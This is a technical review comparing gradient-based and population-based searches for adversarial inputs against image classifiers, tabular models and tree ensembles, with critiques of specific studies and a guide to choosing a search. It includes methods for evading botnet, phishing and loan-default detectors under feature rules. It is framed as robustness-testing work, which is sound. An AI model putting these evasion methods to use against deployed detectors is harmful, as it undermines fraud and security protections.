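Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved that methods that estimate slopes along random directions need at most on the order of d times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent to reach a given accuracy, where d is the number of input dimensions. The proof assumes a convex problem, a gradient that changes smoothly and exact function values. It doesn't cover finding the best of many local optima.

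Methods that only rank candidates, such as DE and CMA-ES, get less information from each query. Suppose the optimum could be anywhere in a box of width 1, and the search must end within r of it in every coordinate. Each comparison has two possible results, so m comparisons can lead to at most 2ᵐ different final answers. Boxes of width 2r around those answers have to cover the whole box, so

2ᵐ · (2r)ᵈ ≥ 1, or m ≥ d · log₂(1/(2r))

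Each halving of r therefore adds at least d comparisons, or 3,072 for the small image. DE with a population of 50 makes 50 comparisons per generation, so it needs at least 62 generations for each halving. Ranking all 50 candidates gives more information per generation, since there are 50! possible orders. But a method that compares candidates only within a generation still needs about 700 queries for each halving. Olivier Teytaud and Sylvain Gelly proved general limits of this kind in 2006.

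Simple methods can come close to such limits on easy problems. Jens Jägersküpper proved that a (1+1) evolution strategy with a suitable step-size rule halves its distance to the optimum of a function shaped like a round bowl in a number of steps proportional to the dimension d. It needs more steps when the function is shaped like a long, narrow valley.

These results all concern how accurately a search can locate an optimum. An adversarial search can stop as soon as it enters a region where the model fails, and that region may be large, so a quick success doesn't contradict these results.

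In thousands of dimensions, a population covers too little of the space to search it globally. Suppose the good basin covers half of the allowed range of every feature. With five features, it fills 1/32 of the feasible set, and a small random population will almost certainly contain a point in it. With 20 features, it fills about a millionth, and 250,000 random points have a 21% chance of hitting it. With 3,072 features, the share is about 10⁻⁹²⁵, so neither an initial population nor a set of restarts will hit it by chance. Good basins in real image networks must be far larger than in this example, because single runs of PGD often succeed.

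### Evidence that networks have many local optima

The best-known evidence is the restart experiment that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. The final losses from 100,000 starts were tightly clustered, but the searches ended about as far apart as random points in the feasible set, and their changes to the input were nearly at right angles to each other. On the line between two end points, the loss dropped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

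The drop shows that the end points were separate local maxima rather than points on one broad plateau. The networks therefore had many local optima, but their losses were so similar that it hardly mattered which one a search found. The finding covers a few images and networks from 2017, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it disproves the claim that many local optima must defeat a gradient search.

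A recent paper draws the opposite lesson. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the search for adversarial inputs is a global optimisation problem and would make a good benchmark for global optimisers. They attacked a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values, and ResNet-18 on the larger ImageNet photographs, with 150,528. Every optimiser maximised

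−ln p − α‖δ‖₂²

where p is the probability of the correct class and α sets a penalty on the size of the change. They tried max-norm budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. Each optimiser had a population of 500, at most 500 iterations and the default settings of a software library.

The seven optimisers were a genetic algorithm, standard DE, three versions of DE that adapt their own settings (JADE, SADE and SHADE), the grey wolf optimiser and INFO. The grey wolf optimiser moves candidates towards the three best ones, and INFO uses weighted averages of candidates. The table gives the success rates of all seven with no penalty and with α = 0.1.

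| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1, no penalty | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2, no penalty | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2, α = 0.1 | ImageNet, ε = 0.1, no penalty | ImageNet, ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 25% | 61% | 57% | 97% | 55% | 90% |
| DE | 29% | 60% | 60% | 74% | 60% | 80% |
| JADE | 27% | 51% | 55% | 82% | 55% | 80% |
| SADE | 29% | 38% | 56% | 66% | 55% | 80% |
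| SHADE | 26% | 40% | 56% | 90% | 55% | 80% |
| Grey wolf | 1% | 32% | 10% | 62% | 10% | 90% |
| INFO | 26% | 26% | 53% | 53% | 50% | 50% |

At ε = 0.01 with no penalty, no optimiser succeeded on more than 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 images, and none succeeded on ImageNet. Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the budget matters most, that a moderate penalty helps most optimisers, and that the genetic algorithm and SHADE best combine high success rates with small changes.

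We can learn very little about optimisation from the results without a penalty. In all but one of the settings with any success, the first success came at iteration 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of zero. The remaining 499 iterations, or nearly 250,000 queries per run, fooled almost no more images. The successes must have come from the random initial population or from a single round of changes to it.

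The size of the successful changes supports this reading. Uniform random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a root-mean-square size of 0.1/√3, or 0.058. The genetic algorithm's successful changes averaged 0.057, and INFO's averaged 0.056. At ε = 0.2, noise would have a size of 0.115, and both optimisers averaged 0.111.

The searches without a penalty also appear not to have worked properly. At ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the genetic algorithm reached an average objective of 0.41 with no penalty and 0.59 with α = 0.1. A penalty can only lower a candidate's objective, so the best value without one must be at least as high as the best value with one. If both averages cover the same images, the searches without a penalty missed better candidates that the penalized searches found. They may have stopped early or stalled, which would also explain why penalizing large changes seemed to raise the success rate.

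With α = 0.1, most optimisers improved after their first iteration, but INFO still gained almost nothing. The genetic algorithm's first success at ε = 0.1 came at iteration 11 on average, and its success rate more than doubled.

The study has no gradient baseline, even though, according to its introduction, the loss and its gradient take about the same amount of computation when training a network. A comparison with PGD would have shown how hard these images were to attack. The budgets are large. A max-norm budget of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual 8/255, at which PGD normally fools an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image. The images that the seven optimisers failed on were therefore probably vulnerable.

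The samples are small too. All the CIFAR-10 success rates are multiples of 1/77 and all the ImageNet rates are multiples of 1/20, which implies 77 and 20 images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 with no penalty, DE succeeded on 22 images and the genetic algorithm on 19.

### Different end points can occur in a convex problem

Zarzecki and Arabas used a separate local search to show that the problem has many local optima. The search raises one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, keeps the change if the objective doesn't fall, and stops when the model fails. It then lowers the changed values one by one, each as far as possible while the model still fails. They took it as evidence of many local optima that runs with different random seeds ended with different pixel changes and different objective values.

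The same thing happens in a problem with only one optimum. Suppose we minimise a² + b² subject to a + b ≥ 1, with a and b not below zero. This is a convex problem, and its only optimum is (0.5, 0.5), where the objective is 0.5. Now shrink one coordinate at a time:

- From (0.9, 0.2), a can shrink to 0.8. After that b can't shrink at all, because the sum is already 1. The search stops at (0.8, 0.2), where the objective is 0.68.
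- From (0.3, 0.9), a shrinks to 0.1 and the search stops at (0.1, 0.9), where the objective is 0.82.

Lowering the larger coordinate and raising the smaller one by the same amount improves either end point, so neither is a local optimum. The search stops only because it can't move two coordinates at once.

Averaging two end points is a simple way to check whether the searches stopped too early. The average of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9) is (0.45, 0.55), which still satisfies the constraint and has an objective of 0.505, lower than at either end point. If the average of two adversarial changes still fools the model and has a better objective than both, the searches probably stopped too early. A tester can also start a gradient search from each end point and see whether the results move closer together.

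The networks in this study very likely have many local optima, as those of Mądry and colleagues did, but the different end points aren't evidence of this. They also don't show that a population would find better optima than PGD with restarts.

### How far gradient search falls short of exact answers

An exact verifier can show how much a gradient search misses. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check the Carlini–Wagner method. They trained a digit classifier with three layers of 24 hidden units, took ten images, and searched for a change that would make the classifier give each image each of its nine wrong labels. Reluplex then found the smallest possible change for each of the 90 cases to within 0.001.

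In the max norm, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases for the ordinary network. The average change was 0.042 for the gradient search and 0.038 for the exact answer, and the average improvement per case was 11.6%. For a network with adversarial training, the verifier finished 81 cases, and the average improvement was again 11.6%. These averages leave out the cases where the verifier ran out of time, which may also have been harder for the gradient search.

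Some individual results were much worse. In many cases the true smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the gradient search found. Carlini and colleagues traced this to local minima, and in the most extreme cases the gradient initially led away from the best answer. Taking a small step towards the known answer before the search helped, but random steps didn't help much. The starting points that led to the better answer were therefore close to the original image but hard to hit by chance.

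These cases are the best support for the argument that gradient search gets stuck, because each restart has a low probability p of succeeding. They don't show that population-based search would do better, since nobody ran it on them.

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact answers at a fixed budget. The table covers four digit classifiers, each trained to resist changes up to the budget shown. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of images that the network originally classified correctly but for which PGD missed an adversarial input within the budget.

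| Max-norm budget | Error on unchanged images | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD missed most often when the smallest adversarial change was close to the budget, because adversarial inputs then fill only a small part of the feasible set. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD from a single random start in this analysis, so restarts would probably have found some of the adversarial inputs it missed. Even so, a miss rate of 43% is too high to treat a failed run as evidence of robustness.

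### What verifiers can settle now

Verifiers now handle much larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest annual contest in which teams run their verifiers on shared problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to compute bounds on a network's outputs. If it can't settle a problem, it splits the problem into smaller ones. On the main set of problems, it produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, which for a robustness problem are adversarial inputs.

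One benchmark shows the limits of the verifier α,β-CROWN, which had up to 1,000 seconds per image on six image networks with 10,000 test images each. It settled 95% of the 60,000 cases and timed out on 2,994. For one wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, it timed out on 14% of the images.

All six networks had special training that makes proofs easier but lowers accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255 classified only 57% to 58% of unchanged images correctly. A verifier will usually leave many more cases undecided on an ordinary network of the same size.

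Exact verification is often practical for small models. The competition includes 186 problems on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units. When researchers first studied these problems, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds per problem.

Some competition problems are hard by design. One benchmark hides counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD, in order to catch verifiers that wrongly claim a proof. Another turns logical formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Solving such formulas is NP-complete, so no known optimiser, whether gradient-based or population-based, can do it efficiently in every case, even if it is called "global".

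Verifiers also make mistakes. On the main set, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a counterexample without supplying one. α,β-CROWN had one such result. For an important claim, a tester should run two independent verifiers.

Running PGD before a verifier makes sense because it takes much less computation, and any adversarial input it finds proves that the network is not robust there. The α,β-CROWN team did this when they built a benchmark for small vision transformers at ε = 1/255. They removed every image for which PGD found an adversarial input in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, and every image that a simple verifier could easily prove robust.

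### Which search to use

If the gradients are sound and the inputs are continuous, PGD or APGD with restarts should come first, even if the model has many local optima. A population-based search is then useful on the inputs that these attacks fail to break. Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs and gives each ten PGD restarts of 100 steps, for 2 million queries in total. If 300 inputs remain unbroken, a population-based search with 10,000 queries for each adds 3 million queries, compared with 10 million if it ran on all 1,000. The tester can include the best PGD candidates in the initial population and finish with a gradient search from the best candidate that the population-based search finds.

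When gradients are masked, repairing them usually gives a stronger search than switching to a population-based method, so masking alone is not a reason to switch. A search that uses only the model's outputs can then serve as a check on the repair.

Slow queries can rule out population-based search. At 5 milliseconds per query, 10,000 queries take 50 seconds, but at one minute each, as with a slow simulation, they take about a week. Bayesian optimisation suits slow queries better. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next query. It works best with up to about 20 variables.

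The table gives a first choice and a check for common situations. Its limits on dimension are rough. If the network is small and has standard layers, an exact verifier is worth adding in any of these situations.

| Gradients | Variables to search | Type of variable | Cost per query | First choice | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Any number | Continuous | Low | PGD or APGD with restarts | Output-only search on the survivors |
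| Masked | Any number | Continuous | Low | Gradient search with a repaired gradient | Square Attack for images, CMA-ES or DE otherwise |
| None | Up to about 20 | Continuous | Low | CMA-ES or DE with several seeds | Finite differences with restarts |
| None | Thousands | Continuous | Low | Square Attack for images, or CMA-ES on a smaller encoding | A different encoding |
| Any | Few possible combinations | Discrete | Low | Try every combination | None needed, since the result is exact |
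| Sound | Many | Discrete | Low | Use gradients to shortlist changes, then test each one | Genetic algorithm |
| None | Many | Discrete or mixed | Low | Genetic algorithm with repair | Random search with the same number of queries |
| Sound | Any number | Continuous | High | A few PGD runs from well-chosen starts | More steps on a sample of inputs |
| None | Up to about 20 | Continuous | High | Bayesian optimisation | Random search with the same number of queries |

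## Tabular data with rules between features

The advantage of population-based search is best documented on tabular data, where each input is a row of named features and rules link some of those features. Typical examples are credit applications, network traffic and hospital records. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* that a credit applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

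Most of the evidence comes from a group at the University of Luxembourg and uses four public data sets:

| Data set | Task | Features | Rules between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Predict which loans will go unpaid | 28 | 10, of which 7 are nonlinear |
| CTU-13 | Detect botnet traffic | 756 | 360, of which 34 are nonlinear |
| URL | Detect phishing links | 63 | 14 |
| WiDS | Predict which intensive-care patients will die | 186 | 30, all linear |

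The loan features fill 47 columns once each category has its own column. In the botnet data, 324 of the 756 features are fixed.

### How MOEVA evolves a row

MoEvA2, the population-based search from the loan example, is a genetic algorithm with three objectives. Later papers call it MOEVA. Simonetto and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Fill the population with copies of the original row.
2. Pick pairs of parents and cut both rows at the same two points. Each child takes the columns between the cuts from one parent and the rest from the other.
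3. Change some of the child's features at random, but leave fixed features alone and keep the others in range.
4. Evaluate the three objectives for each candidate: misclassification, distance and rule violation.
5. Keep the candidates that no other candidate dominates, then the next-best layer, and so on until the population is full. If the last layer doesn't fit, keep the members that make the population most varied.
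6. Repeat from 2 until the generations run out, then look for a candidate that fools the model, stays within the budget and breaks no rule.

Crossover can preserve a rule or break it. Suppose one parent is the earlier interest-free loan of 12,000 over 24 months with an instalment of 500, and the other is a loan of 10,800 over 27 months with an instalment of 400. A child that takes all three numbers from the same parent is valid. A child that takes only the term from the second loan has an instalment of 500 instead of the correct 444.44, a violation of 55.56 before scaling. MOEVA does not repair this child or discard it for breaking the rule. The child survives as long as few other candidates dominate it, and later changes may remove the violation. Because the cuts keep neighbouring columns together, the order of the columns affects how often crossover breaks a rule.

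The number of generations can determine whether the search succeeds. On the botnet network, MOEVA succeeded on 12.92% of the records after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and all of them after 1,000. On the loan network, its success rate was already 95.45% after 50 generations.

### Why the first gradient search did badly

Constrained PGD, the version with penalties and repair, succeeded on only 9.85% of the loan applications, compared with 97.48% for MOEVA. The rules alone don't explain this gap, because ordinary PGD ignored them and still changed the network's decision for only 22.2% of the applications. Dropping the rules enlarges the set of allowed inputs, so ordinary PGD could have returned any input that MOEVA found. It therefore missed adversarial inputs for at least 75% of the applications. The cause may have been a saturated loss or a poor step size, but Simonetto and colleagues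 did not diagnose it. More iterations helped constrained PGD only slightly, raising its success rate from 8.88% at 500 iterations to 10.75% at 2,000.

On the botnet network, by contrast, ordinary PGD failed because of the rules. It fooled the network on every record, but none of the altered records obeyed the rules. MOEVA found a valid adversarial input for every record.

Categorical features can't explain MOEVA's advantage on the loan data, because the budget was too small to change them. The budget was an L2 distance of 0.2, with every column scaled to run from 0 to 1. Switching a category changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which is a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Both methods were therefore searching only over numerical features, where derivatives should be most useful.

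### CAPGD and CAA

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that the gradient search was at fault and rebuilt it. Their method, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), keeps the penalties but makes three changes:

- The search uses the adaptive step size and the momentum of APGD.
- After every step, the search recomputes each feature that a rule defines in terms of other features, such as the instalment.
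- The search runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) combines the two families by running CAPGD on every input and MOEVA only on the inputs that CAPGD fails to break. The 2023 version also included constrained PGD, which the 2024 version omits because CAPGD succeeded on all 132 inputs that constrained PGD had broken and on thousands more.

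That comparison is biased in CAPGD's favor. Constrained PGD uses a fixed schedule that starts with steps of 0.1ε and divides the step size by ten at regular intervals. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the first 142 steps have the full length, which is more than enough. The 2024 tests gave each of these methods only ten iterations, so the schedule divides the step size by ten after every iteration. If each step follows a gradient scaled to length 1, the whole run covers about 0.11ε, far too little to pass the reach check.

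The more useful comparison, with MOEVA, covers five neural networks designed for tabular data (TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME) on each of the four data sets, with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each input, CAPGD ran two starts of ten steps, using about 40 queries, while MOEVA ran 100 generations of 100 children, using 10,000. The table averages the 2024 results over the five networks.

| Data set | Accuracy, no search | Robust accuracy, CAPGD | Robust accuracy, MOEVA | Robust accuracy, CAA | Seconds, CAPGD | Seconds, MOEVA | Seconds, CAA |
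|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.4% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 27.6% | 3 | 95 | 44 |
| LCLD | 67.7% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% | 3 | 70 | 37 |
| CTU-13 | 95.9% | 95.9% | 65.1% | 65.1% | 6 | 113 | 128 |
| WiDS | 76.5% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 45.2% | 3 | 61 | 45 |

Robust accuracy was lower under CAPGD than under MOEVA in 10 of the 20 combinations and lower under MOEVA in 8, though two of these differences were no more than 0.2 points. In the other two combinations, both on botnet data, neither method found any adversarial inputs. Results also varied widely between networks, which the averages don't show. On the loan data, CAPGD reduced VIME's robust accuracy to 2.6%, while MOEVA reduced it only to 24.1%. For TabTransformer, MOEVA reduced it to 10.7% and CAPGD only to 27.1%.

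Running both attacks therefore breaks more inputs than running either one. CAPGD alone succeeded on 477 inputs and MOEVA alone on 953. In the best case, on the loan version of RLN, CAA took a fifth of MOEVA's time because CAPGD left very few inputs for MOEVA to attack. On the botnet data, CAA was slower than MOEVA because the CAPGD runs were wasted. A third method, BF*, which searches a graph of possible changes, broke only five inputs that the other two had not, and in one case took almost three hours.

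The robust accuracies are hard to interpret because these tests cover only one class, such as phishing links or unpaid loans, so a model that flags every input would score 100%. After adversarial training, TabNet's accuracy on unchanged inputs rose from 79.7% to 98.4% on WiDS but fell to 0% on the loans. The model may have learned to give nearly every input the same label.

CAA also fails the test of enlarging the feasible set. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the budget from 1 to 5, robust accuracy on the loan data rose from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG and from 2.2% to 7.1% for TabTransformer. With the larger budget, CAA must have missed adversarial inputs that it had found with the smaller one.

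### Does MOEVA win by searching globally or by handling the rules better?

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues credited MOEVA's success to its global exploration of the feasible set. The 2024 results make this explanation unlikely for three of the four data sets. CAPGD is a local search with two starting points, yet on average it matched MOEVA on the phishing links and loans and beat it on the hospital records. MOEVA also starts fairly locally, because every candidate begins at the original row.

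Simonetto and colleagues' ablations, which remove one part of CAPGD at a time, show what the older gradient search lacked. The table gives the average robust accuracy over the five networks, so a higher number means the removed part mattered more.

| Version of CAPGD | URL | LCLD | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34.3% | 18.3% | 47.3% |
| No repair after each step | 34.3% | 30.3% | 47.3% |
| No start from the original row | 37.2% | 27.5% | 53.2% |
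| No random start | 37.4% | 22.8% | 51.2% |
| No adaptive step size | 47.9% | 23.2% | 63.3% |

Repair made a large difference on the loan data, whose rules include nonlinear equations, and none on the other two data sets. On those two, the step size mattered most, and it is unrelated to the rules. A good part of MOEVA's early advantage therefore came from poor tuning of the gradient-based attack it was compared with.

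The botnet data are the exception. CAPGD found no valid adversarial input for any of the five networks, even with 100 iterations instead of ten. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy to 0% in 100 generations. With 1,000 MOEVA generations, CAA also reduced RLN's accuracy from 94.0% and VIME's from 40.8% to nearly 0%. TabTransformer and STG stayed above 95%.

Both methods use the same rules, so the difference must come from how they use them or how they search. One possible cause, proposed in 2021, is that hundreds of penalty gradients pull in conflicting directions. Another is that CAPGD ranks candidates by the loss minus the total penalty. Suppose a valid adversarial input has a loss of 1.5, and a later candidate has a loss of 2.0 and a violation of 0.2. The later candidate scores 1.8, so CAPGD returns it, and the test counts a failure even though the search had already found a valid adversarial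 input. MOEVA treats violation as a separate objective and can keep both inputs. A population may also reach valid regions that a single search path can't.

Running MOEVA with the loss and penalties added into a single score would help separate these explanations, as would running CAPGD with a separate multiplier for each rule and having it save the best valid candidate. Neither paper includes these experiments. The closest evidence comes from the augmented Lagrangian method of Nishad and colleagues, which uses separate multipliers. On every dataset except the loan data, it roughly matched MOEVA run with a large search budget.

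Rules can also make a population-based search fail. As a defence, Simonetto and colleagues added features that record whether exactly one of two existing features is above its average, required each added feature to match the features it came from, and retrained the models. MOEVA's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network and from 100% to 0% on the botnet network. A search could satisfy all of these rules by recomputing the added features, though this would move the input somewhat further from the original, but MOEVA has no such step. The retrained botnet network may be more robust, or MOEVA may only have been unable to satisfy the new rules. An attack that repairs inputs as CAPGD does would be a fairer test.

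### Later tests

The CAA group later published TabularBench, a public benchmark that uses CAA as its attack and, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues, filters out adversarial inputs that violate the rules. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested two newer models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on three of the TabularBench data sets. Both are transformers that other researchers trained on synthetic tabular data. They read a set of labelled rows as context and predict the label of a new row without further training. The table also includes two tree models, to which CAPGD doesn't apply. Each cell gives the accuracy with no search, with CAPGD and with CAA.

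| Model | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0% | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2% | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2% | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2% | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5% |
| Random forest | 64.6 / – / 27.5% | 95.9 / – / 48.3% | 49.3 / – / 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3% | 97.4 / – / 16.3% | 80.4 / – / 35.7% |

MOEVA contributes more here than it did on most of the 2024 networks. The largest gap is for TabICL on phishing links, where accuracy was 82.9% under CAPGD alone and 20.2% when MOEVA was added. Another result from the same paper suggests that the gradient search was faulty, which makes this gap weaker evidence for population-based search. Djilani and colleagues took the adversarial inputs that CAA had found for RLN, an ordinary network, and tested TabICL on them. Its accuracy fell to 17.5%, lower than under either search that had full access to TabICL.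 TabICL's gradients are therefore probably misleading on this data set, and a repaired gradient search might close much of the gap.

MOEVA also had too few generations. When Djilani and colleagues raised the number from 50 to 200 on the phishing links, the robust accuracy of both foundation models fell by more than half. Dyrmishi and colleagues note in their review that such methods need many model evaluations, and a tester who stops at the default of 100 generations will often overstate robustness.

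*SAGE-5GC* (Manca, Scano and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of malicious traffic in mobile networks with random search, DE and an evolution strategy, changing only features that a sender could control. It reports that such changes can substantially degrade detection. But the comparison does not show how much evolution helped, because random search had one sample per record while each population method had 100 queries. If one random sample succeeds 2% of the time, 100 independent samples will include at least one success 87% of the time. A population of 20 also gets only five generations from 100 queries, and the first is random.

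### Tree ensembles

Random forests and boosted trees such as XGBoost are still common choices for tabular data. Each tree compares features with thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number, and the ensemble adds or averages these numbers. The output is therefore flat between thresholds, so PGD has no nonzero gradient to use.

The same structure makes exact search possible. Suppose two trees score the loan of 12,000 over 24 months, and the model approves it if the total is above zero:

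- The first tree adds 1 if the instalment is below 450, and subtracts 1 otherwise.
- The second tree adds 0.5 if the term is at most 36 months, and subtracts 2 otherwise.

The original loan scores −0.5, so the model refuses it. Lowering the instalment from 500 to 499 doesn't change the score. But there are only four combinations of leaves, with totals of 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −3, and only the first leads to approval. With the amount fixed, an instalment below 450 requires at least 27 months. If the budget allows three extra months, the 27-month loan is an adversarial input, assuming that refusal is still correct. If it allows only two, checking the four combinations proves that no adversarial input exists.

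For a single tree, a tester can check every leaf. An ensemble is harder because the tester has to consider combinations of one leaf from each tree, and the leaves in a combination must be compatible. The random forest in the 2021 loan test had 125 trees. Even with two leaves per tree, there could be 2¹²⁵ combinations, although most would contain leaves that contradict each other. In 2016, Alex Kantchelian, Doug Tygar and Anthony Joseph wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each threshold, and proved that the problem is NP-complete in general. The tester can add linear rules between features to such a program directly, but has to approximate a nonlinear rule like the full instalment formula, or fix some of the features so that the rule becomes linear.

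MOEVA works on trees without modification because it needs only the output score. In the 2021 tests it succeeded on 41.51% of the loans, 39.30% of a set of malware files, 31.89% of the phishing links and 5.41% of the botnet records. An older method for trees that ignores the rules succeeded on 8.50% of the phishing links and on none of the other three datasets. Nobody ran an exact search on these forests, so the botnet figure may be low because the forest is robust or because MOEVA stopped making progress where the forest's output is flat.

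The 2025 results show that MOEVA can miss many adversarial inputs for a random forest. On the loans, it left the forest with an accuracy of 27.5%. Adversarial inputs that CAA had found for VIME, a neural network, reduced the same forest's accuracy to 6.5%, so MOEVA had missed valid adversarial inputs for at least 21% of the loans. CAPGD finds most of CAA's adversarial inputs for VIME, so a gradient search on the neural network beat a population-based search on the forest itself. A tester with a forest too large for exact search should therefore train a neural network on the same data, run CAPGD on it, and try the results on the forest before starting MOEVA. Those that fail can still replace some of the copies of the original row in MOEVA's first population.

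## Changes to a few pixels or words

A budget can also limit how many parts of an input change and leave the size of each change free. A tester may want to know whether one faulty pixel in a camera, or one swapped word in a review, can change a classifier's output. The constraint is then

‖δ‖₀ ≤ k

where ‖δ‖₀, the L0 norm, is the number of entries of δ that are not zero. For colour images, some papers count pixels and others count colour values, of which each pixel has three, so their values of k are not comparable.

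### Choosing places and choosing values

The search has to choose which pixels or words to change and what to replace them with. For a given set of pixels, finding the values is an ordinary box-constrained search, which suits PGD. Choosing the pixels is harder because the number of possible sets grows so quickly. A 32 by 32 image offers 1,024 ways to choose one pixel, 178 million ways to choose three and about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20.

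A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but a sparse search can move a pixel across its whole range. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and a derivative of 3, and another has a brightness of 0.2 and a derivative of 1. The first can rise by only 0.1, for a predicted gain of 0.3, while the second can rise by 0.8, for a predicted gain of 0.8. Multiplying each derivative by the available change, as Sun did for permeability, ranks the pixels better than the derivatives alone if the loss is roughly linear over the whole jump.

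Projection causes more trouble because it moves to the nearest point with at most k changes, which means keeping the k largest changes and resetting the rest to zero. Suppose only one pixel may change, the current change is (0.5, 0), and the derivatives are 1 and 4. A sign step of 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.1), and projection returns (0.6, 0). The second pixel has the larger derivative, but projection resets its change to zero after every step, so the search never selects it. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) report that PGD with this projection is very likely to get trapped in a local maximum.

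### One pixel: differential evolution against trying everything

Su and colleagues avoided the projection by encoding the pixel positions directly. They represented each changed pixel as five numbers: two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. They then used DE to search over these numbers, with a scale factor of 0.5 and no crossover.

Su and colleagues changed the labels that three CIFAR-10 networks gave to 63.5% to 72.9% of images by altering a single pixel. These images came from a version of the data set with unknown added noise, and the networks had already misclassified some of them. On correctly classified images from the original test set, the success rates were 22.6% to 35.2%. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also counts only correctly classified images, which is the sensible rule. The networks are long out of date, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

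DE's contribution is less clear. Random search changed the label of 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of the noisy images, depending on the network, compared with 68.7%, 72.9% and 63.5% for DE. But the paper describes the random search as 100 tries per image and also states that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. If 100 is correct, part of DE's advantage came from making far more queries.

A better baseline is to try every position with every extreme colour. If each of the three colour values is either 0 or 255, there are eight colours, and a 32 by 32 image needs

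1,024 × 8 = 8,192 evaluations

Differential evolution (DE) needed an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations to produce an adversarial image for these networks, which is 1.5 to 2.4 times as many as enumeration needs. One enumeration also covers all nine wrong labels, because each query returns the probability of every class, while Su and colleagues ran a separate DE search for each label.

The enumeration doesn't prove robustness, since an intermediate colour might work where all eight extreme ones fail. Trying all 16.8 million colours at every position would take 17 billion evaluations. A reasonable compromise is to enumerate the extreme colours and then refine the colour at the 20 or so most promising positions.

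The number of evaluations needed for enumeration also grows quickly. Roith and colleagues put it at m³ times the number of pixels for a colour image with m values per channel. At 227 by 227 pixels, the size Su and colleagues used for ImageNet, eight colours require 412,232 evaluations, while DE averaged 25,600. Changing two pixels in a small image already allows 33.5 million combinations. Population-based search is therefore useful for larger images and for changing more pixels, but not for the one-pixel problem on small images that made it famous.

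Differential evolution (DE) encodes pixel changes in a way that has two weaknesses. It adds scaled differences between coordinates, which makes sense if neighbouring pixels have similar effects, but Roith and colleagues describe the loss for one-pixel changes as only weakly structured. A five-pixel change can also be written as 120 different lists, one for each order of the pixels, so when DE subtracts one list from another, it may subtract the position of one pixel from that of an unrelated one.

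Zarzecki and Arabas cite a comparison by Clare and others of genetic algorithms, DE and CMA-ES on CIFAR-10. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists success rates of 42–71% for DE, about 40% for a genetic algorithm and 26–50% for CMA-ES. Those rates come from different data sets and networks, so they don't show which optimiser works best. Enumeration on CIFAR-10 would give a basis for comparison, because it would show how many vulnerable images each optimiser misses.

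### Methods built for sparse changes

*Sparse-RS* (2020) applies a single-candidate random search, like Square Attack's, to the problem. With a limit of 20 pixels, a step might swap two of the chosen pixels for two others. The method needs no projection because it draws only candidates that already satisfy the constraint.

Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD uses gradients but separates the places from the values. It writes the change as

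δ = p ⊙ m

where p holds a proposed change for every pixel, m is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Sign steps update p, as in ordinary PGD. For m, the method keeps a continuous score for each pixel, raises or lowers the scores along the gradient, and chooses the k pixels with the highest scores.

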